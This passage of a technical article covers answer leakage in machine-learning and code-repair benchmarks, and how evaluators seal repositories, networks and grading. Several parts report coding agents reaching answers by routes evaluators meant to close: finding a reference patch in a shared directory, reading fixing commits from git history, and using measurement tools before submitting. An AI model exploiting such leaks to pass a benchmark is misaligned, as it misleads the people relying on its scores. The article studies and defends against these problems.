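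Software engineering is one of the 17 fields. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a 2018 review by Tu and colleagues that found time-related errors in 11 of 58 papers using issue-tracking data. SWE-bench takes its bug reports from the same kind of data.

### Civil wars and hospital records

Kapoor and Narayanan also examined 12 papers on predicting civil wars. Four contained leakage, and those were the same four that claimed complex machine-learning models beat logistic regression, a much older statistical method. Three of the four had filled in missing data incorrectly. The other, a 2019 paper by Aaron Kaufman and colleagues, used illegitimate inputs. (He is not the Kaufman of *Leakage in data mining*.)

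The task was to predict whether a country would be at war in a given year. The data came from an earlier study's file, which listed ordinary predictors such as population and income alongside several other teams' records of civil wars. One column gave the number of wars in progress according to one of those teams. Others, such as the war's estimated length and the rebels' aims, had a value only if a war had started. The models received all the columns as inputs, so the inputs often revealed the answer.

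The columns looked harmless because they were part of a standard dataset. The earlier study had used the dataset more carefully, taking population and income from a previous year because a war can change both. Kapoor and Narayanan found the error by going through the code and data, and they note that nobody could have caught it by reading the paper. They removed the leaking columns and ran the models again:

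| Method | Published accuracy | Corrected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AdaBoost | 99.0% | 97.4% |
| Random forest | 98.9% | 95.9% |
| Logistic regression | 98.7% | 97.2% |
| Always predicting peace | 86.1% | 86.1% |
| Repeating the previous year's outcome | Not included | 97.5% |

Removing the leak lowered AdaBoost's score by only 1.6 percentage points, but that was enough to overturn the conclusion. The model did slightly worse than the simple rule in the last row, which it would have beaten with the leak, so it added nothing beyond the knowledge that wars tend to continue.

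Hospital data can leak answers in a similar way. American hospitals record diagnoses as standard billing codes, which staff finalize only after the patient has left or died. *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* (Ramadan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 92 studies that predicted events during a hospital stay from a widely used public database. In 37 of them (40.2%), the inputs included codes from the same stay, despite a warning in the database's documentation. The codes may have seemed harmless because doctors know some diagnoses, such as a broken leg, soon after the patient arrives.

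Ramadan and colleagues trained a model to predict death in hospital from the codes alone, to show how much the codes reveal. Its AUC was 0.976. (The AUC is the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen one who survived, so 0.5 is chance.) The codes for cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care were among its strongest predictors. The experiment does not measure how much the codes distort a model's score, because this model had no other inputs to use without them.

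Filtering the codes by their apparent dates would not solve the problem. The records include a flag for conditions "present on admission", but staff add this flag after they assign the codes. A repair benchmark that filters text by the date of the event it describes, instead of the date someone wrote it, would make the same mistake.

Inputs dated before the outcome may also leak it. *Prediction of Incident Hypertension Within the Next Year* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2018) reported an AUC of 0.870 for predicting which patients would develop high blood pressure. Chiavegatto Filho, Batista and dos Santos (*Data Leakage in Health Outcomes Prediction With Machine Learning*, 2021) found from the study's appendix that five of the six most important inputs were common drugs for high blood pressure. The prescriptions may well have preceded the recorded diagnosis, so checking the dates would not have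 flagged them. But some of these patients probably had the condition already, and the model may have been predicting when a doctor would record it.

Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues had no corrected score for that study, so they measured the effect of a similar leak in other data. They predicted which COVID-19 patients would enter intensive care, with and without an input showing whether the patient was on a ventilator. Ventilation usually begins after admission to intensive care. Removing the ventilator input lowered the AUC from 0.76 to 0.64. Precision, the share of flagged patients who did enter intensive care, fell from 49% to 17%.

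### Vulnerabilities that nobody had found yet

Vulnerability prediction models estimate which parts of a program are likely to contain security flaws, so developers can inspect those first. They learn from code in which people have already found flaws. In this case, the leak was in the training labels.

Suppose a flaw enters a file in 2014 and someone discovers it in 2018. A researcher wants to know how well a model trained in 2016 would have worked, and downloads the vulnerability database today. The database lists every affected version, so the researcher labels the 2016 file as vulnerable. A team in 2016 would have labeled it safe. If the file is still much the same in the 2017 release used for testing, the model only has to recognize the file to label it correctly.

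In *The Importance of Accounting for Real-World Labelling When Predicting Software Vulnerabilities*, Jimenez, Rwemalika and colleagues (2019) tested the effect of this error on three open-source systems. They trained models once with all the labels and once with only the labels available to developers at the time. They scored the models with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than chance.

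| System | All labels | Labels known at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel | 0.77 | 0.08 |
| OpenSSL | 0.65 | 0.22 |
| Wireshark | 0.43 | 0.10 |

With all the labels, prediction seemed to work best on Linux. With realistic labels, it worked worst there.

This mistake is easy to make because training on past vulnerabilities is legitimate, and splitting the code by release appears to keep out future information. In *An Empirical Study on the Performance of Vulnerability Prediction Models*, Sellitto, Sheykina and colleagues (2023) separated the effect of the release split from that of the labels by testing a model in three ways on two web applications. They first mixed the releases, then trained only on earlier releases but kept all the labels, and finally restricted the labels too. Performance was considerably lower in the second and third settings than in the first, which was artificial.

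Their strictest test may have been too strict, because it also removed later discoveries from the labels used for scoring. A model that correctly flagged a flaw that had not yet been discovered would have been marked wrong. Scoring can legitimately use later knowledge for the same reason that a repair benchmark can use hidden tests.

Performance falls because the model loses information from the future and also learns from worse data, since files with undiscovered flaws now count as safe. *Data Preparation for Software Vulnerability Prediction* (2021) points out that "non-vulnerable" code is code in which nobody has reported a vulnerability. A deployed model has both problems, so the lower scores better predict its performance.

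*One Strategy Does Not Fit All* (Tran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) studies models that judge each code change when a developer submits it. Labels for these changes are still difficult to construct. Researchers usually find the commit that fixed a vulnerability and trace the corrected code back to the commit that introduced the vulnerability. Each label therefore depends on a later fix, so a model trained before that fix could not have had that label.

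The labels also depend on the method used to find the fixes. Tran and colleagues applied three automated methods to OpenSSL. Two of them used the same information but had only 16 commits in common. One of these two found 113 commits that no other method found, and the other found 145. An experimenter who restricts the labels to the right dates can therefore still train on many incorrect labels.

### The correct answer as a stop signal

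Leakage can also occur through feedback. In self-correction, a language model answers a question, reviews its answer and then revises it. Several early experiments reported large gains from this procedure. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, pointed out that some of these experiments had used the correct answer to decide when to stop, so the model never had the chance to change a first answer that was right.

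The instruction to try again revealed that the model's previous answer was wrong. This looked harmless because the correct answer never appeared in the prompt.

Suppose a model's first answer is right with probability a. A review corrects a wrong answer with probability c and spoils a right one with probability w. After one review, its accuracy is

with the stop signal: a + (1 − a)c

without it: a(1 − w) + (1 − a)c

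The distortion D is the difference between accuracy with and without the stop signal, which equals a × w. If the model's initial accuracy (a) is 75%, and it corrects 30% of its wrong answers (c) and spoils 15% of its right ones (w), self-correction raises accuracy to 82.5% with the signal but lowers it to 71.3% without it. An experiment with the signal cannot show any harm from self-correction, however often the model would otherwise spoil its right answers.

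Huang and colleagues repeated the procedure with and without the correct answers. For OpenAI's GPT-3.5, the results were:

| Questions | First answer | Revised, with the stop signal | Revised once, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 75.9% | 84.3% | 75.1% |
| CommonSenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 75.8% | 89.7% | 38.1% |
| HotpotQA (facts from several documents) | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% |

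The gain on CommonSenseQA is less impressive than it looks. Each question has five options, so a program that replaced GPT-3.5's wrong answers with random guesses would correct a quarter of them on its first try and half within two, raising the score to 87.9% without any reasoning. The drop to 38.1% may also exaggerate the model's weakness, because the prompt told it to find problems with its answer, which encourages it to abandon correct ones.

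These figures describe models from 2023, and the paper's title no longer holds as a general claim. Newer models learn to check their reasoning before they answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), for example, describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek rewarded a model for correct final answers, after which the model began to re-examine its own steps. Using known answers in training is legitimate because the model doesn't have them during the test.

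Results on code from 2025 and 2026 still depend heavily on the feedback a model receives. The repair system of Han and colleagues solved far more tasks with the benchmark's hidden tests than with tests it wrote itself. Jha's 2026 experiment compared ways of correcting programs already known to be wrong, so it gives evidence about c, the chance of correcting a wrong answer, but not about w, the chance of breaking a correct one. Evaluating a tool that revises its patches without a reliable test requires both measurements, because the tool could also break a patch that works.

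### A prompt that included the answer key

Ye and Lin (2026), in *Fidelity Is Not Enough*, describe a very direct leak they found in their own benchmark. They work at the chipmaker Infineon, where engineers use an AI agent to extract values from datasheets, the documents that specify how an electronic component behaves. Their main benchmark has 25 such values from three components. For example, an agent might have to find a sensor's maximum supply current and report it with the right unit.

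For each value, the benchmark stored a record with the question and everything needed to grade the answer. The program that built the prompt copied the whole record into the prompt. The agent therefore received the correct value, the page and sentence it came from, the text its answer had to contain, and the margin of error allowed in grading.

Most of the descriptions that people had written to clarify the questions also leaked the answer by paraphrasing it, usually with the number included. Both mistakes are understandable, because the agent needed part of the record, such as the name of the quantity and the operating conditions, and a description is supposed to help the reader identify the right quantity.

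A code review found both leaks late in development. Ye and Lin changed the program to pass on only approved fields, and they rewrote the descriptions. They also had to reword one question because a legitimate operating condition in it happened to equal the answer. They added 12 automated tests to keep the leaks from returning, then reran all the experiments on 18 May 2026.

Ye and Lin did further re-runs as they corrected other problems. One problem was that the agents could use tools to physically measure the components before submitting a value from the datasheet, though they were meant to submit the value first. Before Ye and Lin enforced this order, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had used a measurement tool too early in 80% of its runs and GPT-5.1 in all of them. Enforcing the order did not change either model's score.

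In the final results, both models found all 25 values in each of three repeats. A third model, Qwen3.6-27B, averaged 19, largely because of a fault in the software that served it. The first two models cannot have scored higher with the leaks, because 25 is the maximum. But while the answers were in the prompt, a perfect score was no evidence that a model could read a datasheet. The main results all came after the correction, so they do not show how much the leaks helped Qwen.

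Re-running the models could not undo every effect of the leaks. Ye and Lin had chosen the questions, the text required in each answer and the minimum confidence levels while the prompts still contained the answers. They acknowledge that a threshold chosen because leaky runs passed it would remain contaminated. To check the required text, they had a second person derive it again from the datasheets, without seeing the original version or any model's output. The two versions agreed for 21 of the 25 questions. Of the other four, one had a different unit, one had an apparent copying error, and the second person left two unanswered.

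Even this check leaked answers. An early draft of the second person's instructions gave away four answers. Ye and Lin corrected the draft before the work began, but the final instructions still used a real answer, "1.7", as a formatting example.

### How the leaks reach a repair model

Most of these leaks came from data preparation, where someone kept every column of a file, downloaded the current version of a database or copied a whole record into a prompt. The stop signal in self-correction came from the procedure around the model. A better model would not have removed any of these leaks, because none originated in the model.

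Code-repair benchmarks have the same weakness. A benchmark has to store the bug report, the reference patch and the hidden tests for each task, often in one record, and a short program decides which parts to put in the prompt. If that program includes every field except those on a forbidden list, any new field added later will leak by default. The approved list that Ye and Lin adopted is safer, because a forgotten field is left out of the prompt. It would not have caught their second leak, though, because the description was an approved field that contained the answer. Some of the written requirements in SWE-bench Pro gave away the solution in the same way.

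A team that finds such a leak also has to reconsider the choices it made while the leak was present. Suppose the developers of a repair tool chose a short time limit because the agent always finished within it, then discovered that the prompt had been naming the faulty file. Removing the file name and re-running the benchmark would give a valid score for the current tool, but the time limit might now be too short for an agent that has to find the file itself.

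## Designs that detect or prevent leakage

Ye and Lin discovered that their prompts contained the answer key only because someone reviewed the code late in the project. A team that looks for leaks from the start can work in this order:

1. State the intended use, including who will request the repair and when.
2. List every input, with its date of origin and the material behind it.
3. Remove whatever depends on the fix, or label it next to the score.
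4. Test for leaks that the list missed.

The first step has to come first because it sets the cut-off date for the list.

### A dated list of inputs

Suppose a company wants to know how often its agent will resolve bug reports as soon as they arrive. For the calendar bug, the cut-off is then Monday. A researcher who prepares the task a year later might draw up this list:

| Input | Date of origin | Material behind it | Decision |
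|---|---|---|---|
| Source files | Monday | The last commit before the report | Keep |
| Issue text | Monday, with an edit on Friday | The user's report and a maintainer's addition | Restore Monday's text |
| Ranking of files by number of edits | A year later | The full history, including Thursday's edit | Recompute from Monday's history |
| Installed packages | A year later | The newest releases on that day | Install the versions available on Monday |
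| Paragraph on expected behavior | A year later | The reference patch | Remove or label |

The date alone is not enough to determine whether an input is legitimate. If a localization tool runs on Monday's code a year later, its result has a late date but is harmless, because the tool could have produced the same result on Monday. The third column shows leaks that are not apparent from the date. In the evaluation of TOGA, for example, the entry for the setup code would have been "generated from the fixed version".

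The list of inputs has to include the files and tools an agent can access, as well as the prompt. Whether to remove an input or keep it with a label then depends on the intended use.

### Running the same bugs with and without an input

A paired comparison measures how much a suspect input matters. The same model attempts the same bugs with and without it, and everything else stays the same. Suppose the team tests the paragraph on expected behavior with 200 bugs:

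| | Solved without the paragraph | Not solved without it |
|---|---|---|
| **Solved with the paragraph** | 90 | 30 |
| **Not solved with it** | 6 | 74 |

The model solves 120 bugs (60%) with the paragraph and 96 (48%) without it, so the distortion D is 12 percentage points.

Chance could produce some difference even if the paragraph had no effect. Only the 36 bugs whose result changed help to answer this question. If the paragraph made no difference, each of them would be equally likely to change in either direction, like the toss of a fair coin. The exact McNemar test calculates how often 36 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 30 to 6:

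p = 2 × [C(36,0) + C(36,1) + … + C(36,6)] / 2³⁶ = 2 × 2,391,496 / 68,719,476,736 ≈ 0.00007

Here C(36,k) is the number of ways to choose k bugs from 36. Chance is a very unlikely explanation. An approximate 95% confidence interval for D is 6 to 18 points.

*Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) traces the test to Quinn McNemar in 1947 and recommends it over comparing the two percentages. The percentages alone would give much weaker evidence here. If the 60% and the 48% came from two separate groups of 200 bugs each, the p-value would be about 0.016. The test also works on small samples. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example with 20 tasks, in which one method corrects eight of the other's errors and adds one of its own, for a p-value of about 0.04.

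Readers can't run this test when a paper publishes only percentages. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) compared eight models on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Multilingual before and after the removal of later commits. None of the models scored higher afterwards. Claude Opus 4.7 lost 8.0 points, Kimi 2.6 lost 5.0, and Qwen 3.6-flash lost 2.0, which is a net loss of six tasks. If Qwen lost six tasks and gained none, the p-value is 0.03, but if it lost 16 and gained 10, the p-value is 0.33.

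Some differences are too small for any practical experiment to detect. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026), two models gave different results on 241 questions of a language test, and one model was ahead by a single question. Detecting that difference would require about 2.4 million questions, according to the sample-size formula.

In the 200-bug example, the net change of 24 bugs is a better estimate of the paragraph's effect than 30. Results vary between runs, so some of the 30 probably changed by chance, as did some of the six. Running one condition twice would show how many results change when the input stays the same.

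### Placebo inputs and transcript audits

A placebo, such as the randomly chosen stretches of code in Jha's experiment, shows whether a model benefits from the information in an input or only from having extra text. For the calendar bug, the team could replace the paragraph on expected behavior with an equally long passage from the library's documentation.

A placebo that misleads the model exaggerates the value of the real input. In *PATCHEVAL*, where an imprecise location was worse than none, the precise location produced an average of 11.6 more repairs than the imprecise one, but only 8.0 more than no location. An experiment with a placebo therefore also needs a condition with no input at all. Even then, the result shows only that the input is informative, not that it came from the fix, because the output of a good localization tool would also beat a placebo.

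Both methods require someone to suspect a particular input. Transcript audits, in which people or models read the logs of an agent's actions, can reveal sources of leakage that nobody had considered. *Code Isn't Memory* (2026) describes an audit of 386 runs. Before the runs, the researchers had removed links to the projects' own pages from the problem statements and deleted the fixes from the stored history. The audit found no visits to websites that might host the fix, but it flagged five runs in which the agent had displayed an old commit to a file that the reference patch also edits.

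The paper counts the five as leaks, although the time rule allows commits from before the bug report. An audit needs a date-based criterion, or it will penalize an agent for ordinary research.

Transcripts can also be incomplete. Le and colleagues noticed that some runs of Claude Code took far longer than their commands should have taken. The agent software was sending every shell command to a second model for a safety check, and each request waited about two minutes because the researchers' server didn't recognize that model's name. Neither the agent's transcript nor the harness's logs showed these requests. Although these requests leaked nothing, they show why an auditor also needs a record of network and model traffic.

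An audit cannot detect memorization, because a model can recall a fix without any visible action. It also cannot show whether an agent that looked up the fix needed it. Testing that requires a second run without access to the fix, as in Cursor's sealed runs.

### Tasks that should be impossible

One way to detect memorization is to withhold so much information that a model should fail. Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025), in *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to name the files that a fix would edit. The models received either the issue text alone or the issue text with a list of the project's file paths, but no code or tools.

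The researchers compared SWE-bench Verified with BeetleBox, another collection of bugs, from which they took 500 issues in five popular Python projects. They also used two sets of newer issues from SWE-rebench, a benchmark that regularly adds tasks. Claude 3.5 gave these results, and Claude 3.7's were similar:

| Benchmark | Issue only: all files named | Issue only: at least one | Issue and paths: all files named | Issue and paths: at least one |
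|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (500 issues) | 65.0% | 72.8% | 76.0% | 83.6% |
| BeetleBox (500) | 12.2% | 43.0% | 21.0% | 68.6% |
| SWE-rebench, January 2025 (109) | 17.4% | 34.9% | 43.1% | 87.2% |
| SWE-rebench, September 2025 (50) | 12.0% | 34.0% | 28.0% | 74.0% |

The model had no access to the repository's history, the tests or the web, so leaks through these cannot explain the high scores on SWE-bench Verified. The answers had to come from clues in the issue itself or from what the model learned in training.

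The task is not impossible, though, because issues often name a module or include an error trace, and some SWE-bench issues contain the fix. The model named at least one correct file for 43% of the BeetleBox issues, so clues and guesswork can often be enough.

The fivefold gap in the first column probably exaggerates the effect of memory. When a fix edits only one file, naming all the files is the same as naming at least one. The two measures differ by 7.8 points on SWE-bench Verified but by 30.8 on BeetleBox, which suggests that more BeetleBox fixes involve several files. On the measure that requires only one correct file, the model did 1.7 times as well on SWE-bench Verified as on BeetleBox. When given file paths, Claude 3.5 named at least one correct file slightly more often on the January set than on SWE-bench Verified, although Prathifkumar and colleagues write that the results on SWE-bench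 Verified were always significantly better.

The gap that remains with only the issue as input, 72.8% against 34% to 43%, is still good evidence of memorization, but it doesn't show whether the model remembers the fixes or just the projects. A model that has memorized the layout of Django would use that knowledge on a new Django bug, so this kind of memory would help real users. Prathifkumar and colleagues argue that such knowledge should also have helped on BeetleBox, whose projects include Ansible and LangChain. Comparing old and new issues from the same projects would separate the two explanations better.

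Another approach is to give the model a wrong clue. In *Repairing vulnerabilities without invisible hands*, Camporese and Massacci (2025) propose marking the vulnerable line in Java functions and then shifting the mark by two, four or eight lines in either direction. A model that relies on the mark should produce fewer correct patches when the mark is wrong, while one that has memorized the fix can still write it.

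In an example from Camporese and Massacci, a function converts a list of objects to numbers without checking that each object is a number. They moved the mark four lines up, to a line containing only a curly bracket, and GPT-3.5 still wrote the developers' fix. When they moved it down to the `return` statement, GPT-3.5 wrote a wrong patch.

A model that repairs the function despite a wrong mark must have got the answer some other way. It could have memorized the fix, but the function is only nine lines long, so a competent model could also find the unsafe conversion by reading it. The plan therefore needs its other control, which uses versions of the vulnerabilities that have renamed identifiers or a changed structure and no published fix. If a model succeeds on the original functions despite wrong marks but fails on the rewritten ones, memorization becomes the more likely explanation, although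 a fragile model might also fail on unfamiliar wording.

The plan uses equivalence tests, because failing to find a significant difference is weak evidence that two conditions are the same. In an equivalence test, researchers choose the largest difference they would consider negligible, then show that the true difference is probably smaller. This usually takes a large sample, and Camporese and Massacci acknowledge that their datasets contain only 50 to 100 vulnerabilities. They had apparently not published results by early December 2026.

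### Removing the later history

The surest way to keep an agent from reading the fix in the repository is to delete the history and start again with one commit:

```sh
git checkout <last commit before the report>
rm -rf .git
git init
git add -A
git commit -m "Task start"
```

Le and colleagues prepare their repositories this way. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026) describes a harness that also reduces each repository to one commit, and repeats this whenever it resets the files for a new condition.

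Removing only the commits made after the report takes more care. Git stores commits separately from the branches and tags that point to them, so deleting the branches leaves the commits in storage, and an agent with a commit's identifier can still display it. The harness must also run Git's clean-up command to delete the unreachable commits. In *Code Isn't Memory*, the harness then searches the stored data for any later commit and cancels the run if it finds one.

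Removing later commits from the repository is still necessary when the network is blocked. According to *Arctic-SWE* (2026), the main branch in its training containers was typically thousands of commits ahead of the buggy version, so a model could find the fix with one offline command. The paper also reports that the containers for SWE-bench Pro still include the fixing commit.

Some evaluators rely on instructions instead. The prompt in *MemDev-Bench* (2026) permits only the Git commands that show the current state of the files and forbids reading an installed copy of the project. Such a rule makes violations easy to define, but unlike deleting the commits, it works only if the agent obeys it.

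### Restricting the network and separating the answers

An agent whose web tools are turned off may still be able to download pages from the command line, so the environment itself should block all connections except those on a short list. SplitBench, the framework Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues (2026) describe in *Who Grades the Agent?*, gives the agent at most two routes out of its environment. One goes through a proxy that allows only the sites approved for the task, and the other carries requests to the company that runs the model.

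The second route needs restrictions too, because model providers offer web search on their own servers, and that traffic never reaches the proxy. By default, SplitBench therefore forwards only requests for the model's output and blocks the provider's other services.

An approved package site can still offer a newer release that contains the fix. Houlamy and colleagues cite evaluations in which agents installed such a release. For the calendar bug, a safer package server would offer only versions released by Monday.

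The reference patch and the hidden tests need to be somewhere the agent cannot reach. Le and colleagues recommend separate storage for the agent and the evaluator, after their own agent found the patch in a shared directory. SplitBench goes further and also separates running the tests from judging the results. One of its tasks is to extend a small programming language so that `"abcdef"[::2]` returns `"ace"`. The process has four stages:

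1. The agent edits the language's source code in its own environment, then stops.
2. The framework copies the changed files into a fresh environment with no network access.
3. That environment receives the expression `"abcdef"[::2]`, runs it and returns the result.
4. A separate grader compares the result with `"ace"`, which has never been in either environment.

The test inputs arrive only after the agent has stopped, so it cannot use them to write the patch. Houlamy and colleagues converted 180 of 202 tasks from two existing benchmarks to this design, at a median cost of about $10 each. The new grading agreed with the original on 98.7% of attempts. Most of the other 22 tasks either needed more than a set of files, such as a running service, or had a speed target. A benchmark that drops such tasks covers a narrower range of work.

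Hidden tests can also cause false failures. In one of Le and colleagues' cases, an agent correctly repaired a Go web framework and, as instructed, extended a test for it. The developers' fix had changed the same test, so the evaluator could not apply their version on top of the agent's and recorded the repair as a failure. Such collisions affected up to about 32% of cases in a full run. The researchers now restore the original test files before adding the hidden tests.

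### Private and newly filed bugs

Private or newly filed bugs reduce the risk of memorization, but they still need sealing. Superconductor's audit showed this for private code. A newly filed public bug loses its advantage over older bugs as soon as developers merge a fix, which may happen before most researchers use it.

The cleanest test would run the model before a fix exists and store its patch until the developers finish their own. The fix could then not appear in the prompt, the repository or the model's training data. The test would be slow, because some bugs take months to fix and others are never fixed. The experimenter also could not repeat it on the same bug with a model released after the fix.

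### CyberGym's levels of information

Some benchmarks offer several versions of each task and declare what the agent receives in each. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *CyberGym*, define four levels for 1,507 historical vulnerabilities. The task is to reproduce a vulnerability, not to repair it. The agent has to write a PoC that crashes the program before the fix but not after it. Each level adds to the one before:

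| Level | What the agent receives | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The code before the fix | The project's history |
| 1 | Also a description of the vulnerability | GPT-4.1's rewording of the fixing commit's message |
| 2 | Also a crash trace | A run of the known PoC on the code before the fix |
| 3 | Also the patch and the fixed code | The developers' correction |

*Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) calls level 1 the most realistic because it resembles what a developer has, the code and a bug report, and warns that levels 2 and 3 leak parts of the solution. But the level 1 description also depends on the fix. It typically gives the vulnerability's approximate location and cause, and Wang and colleagues excluded vulnerabilities whose commit messages did not contain enough of this information.

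The crash trace in level 2 could have existed before the developers wrote a fix. Google's automated testing service, OSS-Fuzz, found these vulnerabilities by generating inputs that crashed the programs, and it reported the crashes to the developers, who then fixed them. For a repair task, the trace would be deployment-time information and the level 1 description would be privileged. In CyberGym, however, the answer is the PoC, and the trace comes from running it.

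The level that gives a fair forecast therefore depends on the use. Level 1 suits someone who reads a public advisory after the fix and wants to reproduce the problem. Level 3 suits a security team that wants to know whether attackers could use a new patch to work out an attack on systems that have not installed it. Only level 0 represents the search for unknown vulnerabilities. GPT-4.1 reproduced 3.5% of the vulnerabilities at level 0, 9.4% at level 1, and a much larger share at the higher levels.

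Each CyberGym level adds information to the one before it, so its standard results do not measure how useful a crash trace would be without a description. *ExploitGym* (2026) lets researchers supply or withhold the description, the patch and the triggering input independently. The eight possible combinations are more informative but cost more to run.

Declared levels do not guarantee that a score measures the intended ability. In *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, Ding and Wu (2026) found inconsistent materials in 338 tasks (22.4%). In 110 of them, the description and patch concerned a different defect from the one in the crash report. In a level 1 run they examined, the model GLM-5.3 passed 85.3% of the tasks, but some of its PoCs crashed the program through another defect that the fixed version also happened to correct. Counting only PoCs that triggered the intended defect lowered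 the score to 78.8%, though a language model made many of these judgments and Ding and Wu want independent validation.

### P2Patch

The vulnerability-repair system P2Patch combines several of these measures. Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues tested it in *P2PATCH* (2026) on 101 known vulnerabilities in C, C++ and Java projects. One agent writes a proof-of-concept (PoC) exploit that demonstrates the vulnerability, and another edits the program to block it. The first agent then attacks the patched program for up to four rounds.

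One of the vulnerabilities shows why a single exploit is a poor test of a patch. The Java library plexus-utils extracted archives without checking where the files would go, so a file named `../escape.txt` could land outside the chosen directory. The developers' fix in 2016 required every destination path to start with the path of that directory. But the check compared only characters:

```text
/tmp/x/target           the chosen directory
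/tmp/x/target_EVIL/f    a file outside it that passes the check
```

The developers closed this gap more than nine years later by requiring a separator after the directory's name.

P2Patch's evaluation keeps the exploits that guide the repair apart from those that score it. The separation works in two ways:

- **By interface.** The agents receive the source code, build information and a description of the weakness with its location. They do not receive the vulnerability's official identifier, the developers' fix, any exploit text from advisories or the scoring exploits. Their web tools are off.
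- **By time.** People write the scoring exploits outside the repair process. The harness makes them available only after the agents have finished, when nothing can change the patch.

The researchers sort the scoring exploits, all of which work on the vulnerable version, by whether the developers' fix blocks them. The fix blocks 324, but another 66, covering 40 of the vulnerabilities, still work after it. Because of those 66, a patch can score higher than the developers' own.

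The comparison is paired. A single-pass baseline uses the same model, Claude Haiku 4.5, with the same redacted descriptions, but has no exploit to work from:

| Average share of scoring exploits blocked | Single pass | P2Patch |
|---|---|---|
| Exploits that the official fix blocks (101 vulnerabilities) | 78.1% | 84.7% |
| Exploits that the official fix leaves open (40 vulnerabilities) | 42.1% | 62.5% |

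On the first measure, P2Patch did better on 17 vulnerabilities, worse on three and the same on 81. Both differences remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

The results also show that scoring a repair with the same exploit that guided it can overstate success. In 41 of the 101 runs, the patch blocked the exploit that the agent had worked from, but the attacking agent then found another exploit that worked. Iranmanesh and colleagues re-ran LoopRepair, an earlier system that accepts a patch if it stops the supplied crash. LoopRepair accepted patches for 30 of 40 vulnerabilities, but its patches blocked every scoring exploit in the first group for only 10 of the 39 vulnerabilities with usable results.

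The design still leaves some privileged information in the input. For the Java vulnerabilities, the researchers took the location from a static-analysis tool and checked by hand that it matched the public advisory. The tool's output is legitimate input, but a developer without the advisory would have to pick the real problem out of all the tool's warnings. The scores therefore predict repair performance for a developer who has already confirmed the warning. The researchers state that they study repair, not the earlier step of selecting a warning.

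Each run uses a Git worktree, a separate set of working files that normally shares its stored commits with the original repository. The paper's list of leakage controls does not include removing later commits, so a replication should also confirm that the agents cannot reach the official fix through them.

### The costs of sealing

A single-commit repository also removes older history that a developer would use, such as the earlier fix in the bluemonday case. To measure the effect of this loss, evaluators can compare a model's scores with the history up to Monday and with only one commit. Neither version contains the target fix, so any difference between the scores comes from losing legitimate information.

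A team could reduce the similar drawback of blocking the web by saving the relevant documentation pages from before the cut-off and making them available offline.

No form of sealing removes fixes that the model has memorized. Iranmanesh and colleagues argue that memorization could inflate every score in their study but is a weaker explanation for the differences between methods that use the same model. The argument is reasonable, although one method might still cause the model to recall fixes more often than another.

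Comparing a model's results on older and newer bugs can help detect memorization, but a small sample may miss a real effect. In CyberGym's 2025 tests, GPT-4.1 reproduced 9.7% of the vulnerabilities disclosed before its training cut-off and 5.6% of those disclosed later. The difference was not statistically significant, but the later group had only 142 vulnerabilities and eight successes, too few to rule out a substantial benefit from memorization.

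### A reporting checklist

A paper that forecasts how well a repair model will work in practice should report:

1. The intended user and the moment of the request.
2. Every input, including tools, files and network access, with its date and origin.
3. Any input that depends on the fix, stated next to the score.
4. Results with and without that input on the same bugs, including how many bugs changed in each direction.
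5. How the team removed later history, which sites the agent could reach and how the team checked both.
6. Where the harness stored the reference patch and the scoring tests, and whether any test results reached the model.
7. The dates of the fixes and of the model's training cut-off, with the results of any test for memorization.
8. The criteria and error rate of any transcript audit, along with the transcripts.
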